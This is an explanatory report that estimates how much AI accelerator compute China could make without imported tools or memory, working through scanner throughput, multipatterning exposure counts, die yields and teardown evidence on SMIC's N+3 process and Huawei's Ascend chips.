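# How much AI compute China could produce with an all-domestic semiconductor toolchain

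## What "all-domestic" means and how AI compute is counted

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. China has its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. But the machines that make these chips are largely imported, as are some of the memory and silicon inside the chips. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict what their toolmakers may sell to Chinese chip plants. How much AI compute China could produce each year without any of these imports depends on machines and yields, but also on what counts as an import and which unit is used to measure compute.

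### How an accelerator is made

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers use specialised software to turn a circuit's logic into a physical layout. Mask makers then write that layout onto photomasks, plates that work roughly like stencils.

Fabrication starts from a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuit on it in layers by repeating one cycle many times. Deposition tools lay down a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor. A coating tool covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The scanner, or lithography machine, shines ultraviolet light through the mask to project its pattern onto the resist, and a developer then opens gaps in the resist along that pattern. Etching tools remove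 the film under the gaps, and cleaning tools take off the leftover resist and residue. Ion implanters drive foreign atoms into the silicon to change how well parts of it conduct. Polishing tools flatten the surface with a chemical slurry. Throughout, metrology tools check the size and position of features and inspection tools look for defects, so that the fab doesn't keep processing spoiled wafers. The fab makes the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them, in hundreds of steps.

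The scanner limits how fine the pattern can be, mainly through the wavelength of its light. The oldest type still in common use, i-line, works at 365 nm and the krypton fluoride (KrF) type at 248 nm. Immersion DUV scanners use 193 nm light and a film of water under the lens; they are the most advanced kind China can import, and nearly all come from the Dutch firm ASML. EUV scanners, at 13.5 nm, come only from ASML, which has never delivered one to China. A single immersion exposure can print chips of the 28 nm class. To reach the 7 nm class with the same machine a fab has to build up one layer's pattern in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. (Names such as "7 nm" label generations of process, much as "4G" and "5G" do, and no longer match any dimension on the chip.)

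A saw then cuts the finished wafer into dies, and testers discard the ones that fail. The share that works is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies grow, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone dies working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. This is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950.

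An accelerator also needs memory close to its logic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with vertical copper connections running through them. Making it requires its own etchers to cut the vertical holes, grinders to thin the wafers, and bonders to join the layers. Packaging tools then place the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The package then goes through final tests, where a failure wastes any working logic dies and memory stacks inside it.

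### Three meanings of "domestic"

In the loosest sense, a chip is domestic, or "Chinese-made", if a fab in China fabricated it, whatever tools the fab used. One example is the processor in the smartphone that Huawei launched in September 2023. It came from a 7 nm-class process in China, and Grunewald and Phenicie describe it as indigenously fabricated while noting that the equipment was foreign. Chinese fabs imported about 180 DUV scanners between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and chips made with those scanners are domestic only in this sense. Most headlines and production totals for "Chinese AI chips" use this sense or an even looser one. Some of the chips in those totals don't meet this definition, since a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

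Descriptions of memory are just as loose. Epoch AI's scenario in which Huawei uses "only Chinese-made HBM" excludes foreign memory but still allows foreign tools in the fabs.

A stricter sense of "all-domestic" requires Chinese tools. The closest thing to a working example comes from the scanner maker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). According to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, SMEE says that its i-line and KrF scanners run on the production lines of leading Chinese logic and memory makers and have supported an output of more than 10 million wafers. This is a company's claim in a state newspaper, and it is in tension with AI Futures Project's finding that SMEE's tools had gone mostly into packaging and had failed to break into the demanding front end of the fab. Even if true, the claim covers only the scanners on the line,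 and these are older types that cannot print the critical layers of an accelerator.

"All-domestic" is stricter still. The chip must be made in China with Chinese tools whose critical parts are also Chinese, and the memory in the package must meet the same test. No known accelerator meets this standard. The closest thing to an example is a target that a group of Chinese academics and industry executives proposed for the country, in an article quoted by AI Futures Project. They called for the trial operation of a "fully domestically-sourced 7 nm production line", which implies that China did not yet have one.

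In news reports, a "homegrown" scanner has so far meant one that a Chinese company developed and assembled, even if some of its parts were imported. An all-domestic scanner would have no imported parts. In July 2026, news outlets reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, says that some critical parts still come from Japan. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, which had absorbed teams from SMEE and from a younger firm, Yuliangsheng. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, tested an earlier Yuliangsheng machine in 2025, and *SMIC tests domestically developed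 immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that most, but not all, of its components were Chinese.

Which parts are foreign matters more than how many. A scanner cannot work without a light source, precision optics, moving stages for wafer and mask, measurement systems and control software, so a Japanese export restriction on one of these could stop a machine whose parts are 95% Chinese. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* notes that nobody outside the programme knows which of these components China makes itself.

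The definition also doesn't settle whether materials must be domestic. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese producers hold less than 1% of the market for the photoresists that KrF and 193 nm scanners use, so a fab that uses only Chinese machines might still depend on Japanese chemicals. Chip designers have also relied on American software, though Grunewald and Phenicie point out that they can sometimes pirate it. An estimate that counts only tools, parts and memory is therefore generous to China in this respect.

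The strict sense of "all-domestic" matters for treaties because several proposals for international limits on AI would enforce them through the chip supply chain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because such a bottlenecked supply chain is easier to secure. *Article VI*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would start with HBM production, logic fabs, packaging and EUV machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on TSMC's dominance in advanced packaging, and treats covert fabs as infeasible for frontier chips today, but not once a treaty's threshold has fallen far enough. An all-domestic chain would bypass ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers, so its output would not appear in their records. Inspectors inside Chinese fabs could still count the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International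 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes registering and inspecting production sites, but that requires China's consent and knowledge of where the fabs are. If either is missing, the treaty's other parties would have to estimate how much compute the chain could produce.

### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ so much in power that a plain count of chips is nearly useless. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak arithmetic rate. The H100 began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's version is

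H100e = number of chips × (the chip's dense FP8 rate ÷ 1,979 teraflops)

where a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, FP8 is a format that stores each number in eight bits, "dense" excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros, and 1,979 is the H100's own rate. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip with the faster memory, reaches about 1,000 teraflops. That makes it about half an H100, and 100,000 of them come to roughly 50,000 H100e.

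How a chip compares with the H100 depends partly on the number format. The older Ascend 910C has no native FP8 support, so Epoch AI compares the two chips in FP16, a 16-bit format in which the H100 runs at 989 teraflops. For a developer who works in FP8, a 910C equals only about half as many H100s as its FP16-based score indicates, because only the H100 doubles its speed in that format.

The formula leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic die and therefore the same H100e score. The 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper kind of memory instead of HBM, moves 1.6. This difference matters little while a language model processes a prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, but a great deal while it generates its answer, because the chip must then read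 the model's weights from memory repeatedly. The score can also understate a Huawei chip's performance. The 950DT has about the same bandwidth as an H100 but half the arithmetic speed, so on memory-bound work it could perform closer to a whole H100 than to half of one. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 will be about 1% of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic and 3.2% measured by bandwidth.

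H100e also doesn't account for interconnect, the links between chips. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from one another, so two clusters with equal H100e can train the same model at quite different speeds. Huawei already ships a system that links 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI notes that at that size, data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much this reduces performance.

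Software also affects how much a chip produces. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that changing the program that serves the model raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (word fragments) per second on identical Nvidia hardware. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Because of the software, Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to fall short of its H100e figures. For training in particular, those figures seem closer to a ceiling than to an average.

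### From scanners to a stock of compute

All-domestic output can be estimated in steps, starting with lithography. Multiplying the number of working scanners by the exposures each can make in a year gives the total exposures available. Dividing that total by the exposures each wafer needs, which multipatterning increases, gives wafers per year, provided that etching, deposition and other tools can keep pace. Multiplying wafers by dies per wafer and by yield gives good dies, and dividing those by the dies in each package (two for the Ascend 950) gives the number of packages the logic supply allows. The HBM supply sets a separate limit on the number of packages. The lower of the two limits, minus packaging losses, gives the number of finished packages, and multiplying that by H100e per package gives H100e per year. Adding up the yearly figures and subtracting chips that have failed or gone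 out of use gives the accumulated stock, which is the supply available for building large clusters.

Errors compound when the terms of an estimate are multiplied together. If three of the terms are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be eight times too high or too low. But if memory supply limits the number of finished chips, even a large error in the estimated logic yield may not change the total, because the extra logic dies would have no memory to go with them.

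The logic and memory counts also depend on each other, because both kinds of chip require scanners. The memory maker CXMT is a reported customer for the first Chinese immersion machines, along with the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and every scanner that goes to CXMT is one fewer for logic. In a year of fast growth, the total also depends on when scanners enter production. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a wafer and a finished accelerator, so a scanner that enters production in the autumn adds nothing to that year's total.

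## Wafer output per scanner, calculated from the optics

The number of wafers a scanner can finish in a year depends on how many times each wafer must pass through it. Wafers of 7 nm-class chips made without EUV need several dozen passes, because the light's wavelength is too long to print the finest layers in one pass.

### The resolution limit

ASML gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print as

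CD = k1 × λ / NA

where CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The coefficient k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the mask, the resist and the angle of the light, and it cannot go below 0.25.

An immersion scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Its aperture is at most 1.35, the value for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. Water makes this possible, since the aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. With k1 at its floor, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* comes close, with a listed resolution of 38 nm. That corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27, so better masks or resists could improve the resolution only slightly.

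Much of a chip consists of parallel lines, whose pitch is the width of one line plus one gap. With a 38 nm limit on both line and gap, the minimum pitch is about 76 nm. The finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip have much smaller pitches. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process and measured pitches of 32.5, 38 and 40 nm in its three lowest wiring layers. Some higher layers have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, which a single exposure can just print.

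### Multipatterning, step by step

The simplest way past the limit is to print the layer in two rounds. The fab exposes and etches one set of lines at a pitch the scanner can handle, coats the wafer with resist again, and exposes and etches a second set in the gaps between the first. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. It halves the pitch but takes two scanner passes for one layer. Each additional round adds another pass.

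Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets the same density of lines from one pass. The scanner prints temporary ridges, known as mandrels. A deposition tool coats them with a thin film, and an etcher then removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each ridge. Another etch removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls from each, called spacers, which serve as the stencil for the final etch. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the deposition and etching, with the first spacers as the new ridges, and gets four lines from each original ridge. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses SAQP to make the transistor fins of N+3, starting with ridges at a 128 nm pitch and ending with a grid at a pitch of about 32 nm.

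William Arnold of ASML writes in *EUV Lithography* that double patterning with spacers reaches lines of about 20 nm and quadruple patterning about 10 nm. Both require extra masks, etching and deposition.

Spacer methods save fewer scanner passes than this suggests, because they produce only long unbroken lines. A circuit needs breaks in those lines, so the fab has to print a cut pattern on top. In a 2023 article on the industry site SemiWiki, Fred Chen expects two cut masks for a layer with a pitch between a quarter and a half of the resolution limit. A layer made by SADP can therefore take three exposures in all. Chen also cites Chinese researchers who have considered six masks for one layer of a 5 nm-class chip.

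LELE adds work mostly for the scanner, while SADP and SAQP add it mostly for etchers and deposition tools. A fab with few scanners can therefore use SADP or SAQP to replace a limited amount of scanner time with etching and deposition time. It then needs many etchers and deposition tools, and they must be very uniform because the thickness of the deposited film sets the width of the line.

### Exposures per wafer

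No public source gives a measured count of immersion exposures for SMIC's processes. Estimates for the 7 nm class without EUV range from 34 to 60.

The lowest figure comes from Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and technology chief, who said in September 2014 that a 7 nm chip would need 34 immersion steps, against nine with EUV. (The source is a trade report, as quoted by a user in the AnandTech forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*.) He was forecasting, years before anyone sold such a chip, and he had EUV machines to sell, which gave him a reason to make immersion look laborious. According to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, he said the worst single layers would need up to 13 passes.

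The SemiAnalysis article *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimates that SMIC's 7 nm-class process has over 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. To be cautious, it assumes that the best immersion tools expose 60 layers, though it notes that older machines could handle some of them. About 40 looks like the best single estimate of the number of layers that need immersion. The rest can go to KrF and i-line scanners, types that SMEE says it already supplies.

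The count for the 5 nm class has to be derived because TSMC, the obvious reference, makes its 5 nm chips with EUV. TSMC published a graph comparing its 5 nm process with a hypothetical version without EUV. From measurements of the bars, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates about 87 masks for TSMC's 7 nm process, 81 for 5 nm with EUV and 115 for 5 nm without it. These totals include the coarse layers that older scanners print, but the 28 extra masks between 7 nm and EUV-free 5 nm should be nearly all immersion. Adding them to the 40 immersion exposures for 7 nm gives 68 per wafer.

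That figure could easily be off by 20 in either direction. Scotten Jones, who models process costs, estimated on SemiWiki that TSMC uses 78 masks at 7 nm and 70 at 5 nm, where more than ten EUV layers replace more than 30 immersion layers. By those estimates, a 5 nm process without EUV could need as few as a dozen more masks than 7 nm. Combining the lowest and highest figures gives a range of roughly 45 to 90 exposures. SMIC's N+3 probably needs fewer than a true 5 nm-class process, because Ahmad and Wagner found that its transistor density is closer to that of TSMC's 6 nm process than that of TSMC's 5 nm process.

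### Wafers per scanner

With an exposure count, yearly output follows:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × productive hours ÷ exposures per wafer

"Wafers per hour" here counts single passes through a scanner. A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour exposes 275 wafers once each, and a wafer that needs 40 exposures goes through 40 times.

Quoted scanner speeds can overstate output because toolmakers measure them at a favourable dose, the amount of light the resist receives, and a fab that needs a higher dose has to scan more slowly. Patel and colleagues assumed that SMIC runs a somewhat older model at twice the dose behind ASML's claim of 330 wafers an hour, and estimated about 165 passes an hour. Their estimate is deliberately cautious, because part of the time goes into moving and measuring the wafer, which takes no longer at a higher dose.

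Productive hours are harder to estimate. ASML claims more than 97% uptime for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, but an available machine may still be waiting for wafers, running test wafers or repeating a failed exposure. The calculation below assumes that a modern ASML scanner does useful work for 80% of the year.

ASML's NXT:1950i is a reasonable model for the slower tool. Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* gives its throughput at release in 2010 as 175 wafers an hour. Reducing that in the same proportion as Patel and colleagues' figure (165 out of the newer tool's 275) leaves 105. A machine with that throughput that breaks down often and works only half the year is a plausible stand-in for an early Chinese immersion scanner, though the throughput and the operating time are both assumptions, not measurements of any Chinese machine.

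| | Modern ASML tool | Slower, less reliable tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated passes per hour | 275 | 175 |
| Assumed passes per hour in production | 165 | 105 |
| Productive hours per year | 7,008 | 4,380 |
| Passes per year | 1.16 million | 0.46 million |
| 7 nm-class wafers per year, at 40 exposures | 28,900 | 11,500 |
| 5 nm-class wafers per year, at 68 exposures | 17,000 | 6,800 |

The modern tool is about two and a half times as productive as the slower one. Its 7 nm-class output is equivalent to about 2,400 wafer starts per month, compared with just under 1,000 for the slower tool. The number of exposures per wafer matters nearly as much as the choice of tool. The modern tool's yearly output falls from 34,000 wafers at 34 exposures per wafer to 19,300 at 60.

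Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion scanners, and thought it could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month. At 165 passes an hour and 60 exposures a wafer, the scanners would have to run every hour of the year to produce that many. If they were productive 80% of the time, they would produce 24,000. Even at 50 exposures a wafer, the rumoured 50,000 wafers a month would require each scanner to make about 230 passes an hour without stopping.

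About 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C fit on a wafer. If only a quarter of them work, a wafer gives 20 good dies, and Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026 would take 80,000 wafers. Three modern scanners could expose that many in a year at 40 passes per wafer. So could seven of the slower tools, or twelve if the process were 5 nm-class. A real fab would need spares, and the calculation assumes that the slower tools can print a working 7 nm-class chip at all. If they can, China wouldn't need hundreds of domestic scanners to match its current volume of AI logic.

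### The American Enterprise Institute's fleet estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind, for imported machines, is in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It starts from the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales that year, so Fedasiuk and Torres infer that China acquired close to 90 machines. Using a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour and a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes per machine per year, they conclude that these machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts, even with terrible yields.

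The ceiling of about 2.4 million wafers a year is 275 wafers an hour multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. It uses the lower of the two speeds (330 wafers an hour would give 2.9 million) but assumes the scanner never stops. It also doesn't allow for higher doses, because 275 is the rated speed ASML (2015) announced for a new model.

The number of machines is an inference too. A share of sales equals a share of machines only if Chinese customers bought the same mix of models as everyone else. If the 70% refers to revenue and they preferred cheaper models, the true count would be above 90. Some scanners shipped in 2024 would also not have entered production until later. The report never states how many immersion exposures per wafer its wafer total assumes. It mentions more than 80 lithography steps, of which the dozen or so most critical need doubling or quadrupling on immersion tools.

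The conclusion still holds up quite well as arithmetic. Ninety machines at 2.4 million passes each make 217 million passes, enough for 5.4 million wafers at 40 exposures per wafer or 3.6 million at 60. At the more cautious 1.16 million passes per machine, they make 2.6 million wafers at 40 exposures or 1.7 million at 60. Even if China had received only half of ASML's shipments, the cautious figure would be about 1.9 million wafers at 40 exposures. The American Enterprise Institute's total is probably too high by about a factor of two, but half of it is still far more than Huawei needs.

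It is less useful as a forecast of AI chips. The machines went to many Chinese fabs, most of which bought them for older logic or for memory, and a scanner printing 28 nm-class chips for cars isn't available for accelerators. The fleet also contributes nothing to all-domestic output, because every machine in it is Dutch. The scanners depend on foreign upkeep too. According to the report, they need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site.

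### How overlay error turns exposures into lost yield

Each additional exposure takes scanner time and has to line up with those before it. The accuracy of this alignment is called overlay. Suppose a fab uses LELE to make lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps. If the second exposure lands 3 nm off, each of its lines has a gap of 17 nm on one side and 23 nm on the other. The narrower gap can leak current or short-circuit, and a vertical connection that lands 3 nm off its line makes poorer contact or touches the neighbouring line. Line widths also vary, and *Holistic lithography and metrology's importance in driving patterning fidelity* (van den Brink, 2016) combines this variation with overlay error as edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should be and where it is.

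Alignment errors also accumulate when two exposures are each aligned to a third instead of to each other. If each has an independent error of 3 nm, the typical error between the two is 3 × √2, or 4.2 nm, which is about a fifth of a 20 nm gap.

Older scanners lag further behind in overlay than in speed. Raaijmakers gives the overlay error of the 2010 tool as 3 nm, against 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1 nm for the NXT:2050i. Overlay also depends on how a fab uses its scanners. In 2015 ASML announced an error of 1.2 nm for the NXT:1980Di when the same wafer table holds the wafer for each exposure, while the newer NXT:1980Fi has a listed error of 2.5 nm between different machines. A fab can therefore get better overlay by sending a wafer back to the same scanner for every critical layer, but then wafers queue for one machine while another stands idle. Matching machines would presumably be harder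 still in a fab that mixes Dutch and Chinese scanners.

Spacer methods avoid part of the problem because the deposited film sets the distance between lines without a second alignment. But if the film is slightly too thick or thin, line widths alternate. Ahmad and Wagner saw this in N+3's finest wiring, where widths vary between 21.5 and 24 nm. The cuts still need accurate alignment.

If the fab detects a bad exposure before etching, it can strip the resist and print again, which takes another scanner pass. After etching, the damage is permanent, so small losses compound. If each of the 28 additional exposures in a 5 nm-class process independently ruined 1% of the dies, 75% would survive all 28; at 2% each, 57% would. These rates are only illustrative, but they give a drop of about the size that the consultant Sam Wang expects. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* reports Wang's yield estimates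 for three Huawei chips, which range from 25% to 46% on a 7 nm-class process and from 15% to 36% on a 5 nm-class one. The chip with the lowest yield, which appears to be a large AI accelerator, would lose two-fifths of its working dies in the move to the 5 nm-class process, in addition to needing more scanner time.

Going from 40 exposures to 68 cuts a scanner's wafer output by 41%. If yield also falls by 40%, the scanner produces about 35% as many good dies of a given size. Each die holds more transistors, so compute falls by less than the number of dies, but a country short of scanners might still do better to stay with the 7 nm class.

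### What a 5 nm-class process costs without EUV

The American Enterprise Institute also states that SMIC's 5 nm-class process is 40 to 50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent. Its report cites a March 2025 news item, one of several that appeared that week. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated a version of the claim from the technology site Wccftech, which said SMIC's wafers could cost up to 50% more. Wccftech relied on data from the South Korean broker Kiwoom Securities that a social media account had passed on. In a Korean article copied to a SemiWiki forum, the Kiwoom analyst says only that the *price* is expected to be 50% higher, because of low yield.

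The 40 to 50% range seems to come from an earlier Financial Times report. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of it, *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people connected to Chinese chip designers said that SMIC charges 40 to 50% more than TSMC for both 5 nm and 7 nm products. This range describes the prices customers pay or were quoted. SMIC's costs could be much higher than those prices suggest if the state or Huawei absorbs losses, or lower if SMIC is overcharging customers who cannot go to TSMC.

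Estimates of the cost of doing without EUV vary widely. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that it would raise lithography costs at 5 nm by 55 to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the whole wafer would cost about 20% more, before accounting for any loss of yield. Chen argues that two immersion exposures cost less than a single EUV exposure. Engineers quoted by Asia Times said that a 5 nm chip made without EUV can cost several times as much as one made with it.

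Much of this disagreement may come from confusing the cost of a wafer with the cost of a working chip. If a wafer costs 20% more and gives a third as many good dies, roughly the yield Kiwoom expected relative to TSMC, each good die costs 3.6 times as much. A 20% premium per wafer is therefore compatible with a chip that costs several times more, and the 40 to 50% figure measures neither. Yield matters more than price for estimating volume, because Beijing can subsidise an expensive wafer but cannot sell or use its defective dies.

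## SMIC's processes and yields, from dismantled chips

SMIC does not publish yields for its most advanced processes, or even a roadmap that names them. Outsiders know how the processes work mainly because laboratories buy Huawei phones and take apart the SMIC chips inside. A dismantled chip doesn't reveal the yield, so the available yield figures come from calculation, leaks and assumption.

### What a teardown can measure

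The laboratory removes the memory and reads the maker's marks on it. It photographs the bare logic die to measure its area and the size of each block, then cuts thin slices through the transistors and wiring and measures the pitch of each layer under an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner found that the die in the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone processor of late 2025, is about 140 mm², with gates 57 nm apart. Its rows of cells are 228 nm tall, compared with 252 nm in SMIC's previous process, N+2.

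One phone may not represent the rest, so a laboratory that opened only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about where Huawei gets its memory. The 12 GB version that Ahmad and Wagner opened had Samsung memory. Some of their 16 GB phones also had Samsung memory, and others had memory from CXMT.

Dismantling a chip can show how its layers were patterned, but not who built the machines. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double from quadruple patterning in their slices, but they declined to say which layers of a TSMC 6 nm chip came from an EUV scanner. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, from the commercial chip-analysis company TechInsights, reconstructs the full set of masks, with the type of lithography for each layer. Those details, which TechInsights sells to subscribers, could replace the rough estimates of exposures per wafer with a count. Information about the toolmakers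 has to come from other reporting. According to the technology site 3DTested, SMIC developed N+3 on equipment it bought before 2022, plus some domestic tools.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction, so a future chip with N+3's dimensions might not come from SMIC.

Teardowns also can't measure volume or yield. A retail phone contains only dies that passed testing, so taking it apart doesn't show how many were scrapped.

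### Two figures for the density of N+3

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030 as an N+3 chip in December 2025. It described the process as an evolution of SMIC's 7 nm class, "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor unit, gives the Kirin 9030 Pro about 155 million transistors per square millimetre in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). That would make it denser than a TSMC 5 nm chip, which is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' description. Epoch AI uses 113 million when it compares SMIC with TSMC, and 155 million when it describes Huawei's roadmap.

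Both figures describe the same flat chip, and the difference almost certainly comes from the formula. The lower figure matches Ahmad and Wagner's 113.4 million. They average two standard circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40%. Real circuits like these don't fill every position, partly because neighbouring cells need a strip of isolation between them.

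If every gate position instead held its full pair of transistors, each pair would occupy 57 × 228 nm, or 12,996 nm², and a square millimetre would hold 154 million transistors. That is within 1% of Huawei's figure and 35.7% above Ahmad and Wagner's. Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) cites a consultant, Wu Zihao, who says Huawei's choice of coefficient inflates its densities by the same 35.7%.

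The 113 million figure is the one to compare with other manufacturers' processes. Ahmad and Wagner used the same method to put TSMC's 6 nm process at 107.7 million and a process on par with TSMC's 5 nm at about 138 million. N+3 is therefore slightly denser than TSMC's 6 nm process and about 18% less dense than the 5 nm-class process.

Huawei's next phone chip stacks two layers of logic, a technique the company calls LogicFolding, and He gives its density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Wu corrects this to 175 million. Stacking fits more transistors into each square millimetre of the finished chip, but it doesn't yield more transistors per wafer, because the fab has to pattern both layers. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030.

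### From a phone chip to an accelerator

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. TechInsights expected low yields because the process was new and relied on DUV, and because AI dies are much larger than phone dies. It inferred this from the dimensions and the age of the process, without a measured yield.

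Huawei was already using N+3 for an accelerator, the Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, the chip's two dies of about 400 mm² are made on the process, and the 950PR version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also names N+3 as the process, but it puts samples in January and full-scale shipments not until the second half of the year. The evidence for the 950 is thinner than for the phone chip, and part of Epoch AI's account of its layout relies on a purported photograph.

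Differences in die size explain most of the disagreement. By May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) had concluded that a smaller die with advanced packaging would let Chinese firms reach "reasonable yields" and large volumes. Huawei had made that change when it moved from the 910C, whose dies are about 665 mm², to the 950.

The simplest model of yield shows how much the change helps. It treats defects as specks that land on the wafer at random:

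yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A × D is the average number of fatal defects on a die, and the exponential gives the share of dies that have none.

In one example, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a phone chip with a 137 mm² die. This gives a defect density of D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, a 400 mm² die would have 1.04 fatal defects on average and a yield of about 35%. The yield would fall to 12% for an 800 mm² die, which is close to the largest a scanner can print.

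The number of dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d is roughly

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die this gives 177 − 33, or about 143 with the rounding done at the end. About 50 of them would work, enough for 25 Ascend 950 packages before packaging losses. The same wafer would hold about 80 dies of 665 mm², of which 14 would work, enough for seven packages of the older design. The smaller dies give more than twice the area of working silicon from each wafer.

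This calculation depends on the assumed 70% yield, which nobody outside SMIC and Huawei can check. It is also for the Kirin 9020, which SMIC makes on N+2. The Kirin 9030 is nearly the same size, so the calculation would apply to it too if SMIC's N+3 yield were equally good, but that is a second assumption.

| Assumed yield of a 137 mm² phone die | Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Yield at 800 mm² |
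|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.51 | 13% | 19 | 2% |
| 70% | 0.26 | 35% | 50 | 12% |
| 85% | 0.12 | 62% | 89 | 39% |

A modest error in the phone chip's yield leads to a large error in the estimate for the accelerator. From the top row to the bottom, the phone chip's yield rises 1.7-fold, while the number of good accelerator dies rises nearly fivefold.

The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, so the same number of defects ruins fewer dies. A common correction replaces the exponential with (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% yield for the phone die, the yield is 41% at 400 mm² and 22% at 800 mm². Huawei may also be able to sell a die with a few dead cores as a slower product, since an accelerator has many copies of the same core.

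Even at the lowest yield in the table, 19 good dies per wafer, five modern scanners could cover Huawei's current volume. Tom's Hardware puts the 2026 target for the 950PR at roughly 750,000 units, which would require 1.5 million good dies, or 79,000 wafers at that yield.

### Yields that people have reported

SMIC can observe its yields directly, and a customer can calculate them by counting the good dies on each wafer it buys. Toolmakers, brokers and journalists have to infer yields or hear them from someone else. Most published figures also omit die size, or don't make clear whether a working chip that misses its target speed counts as a failure.

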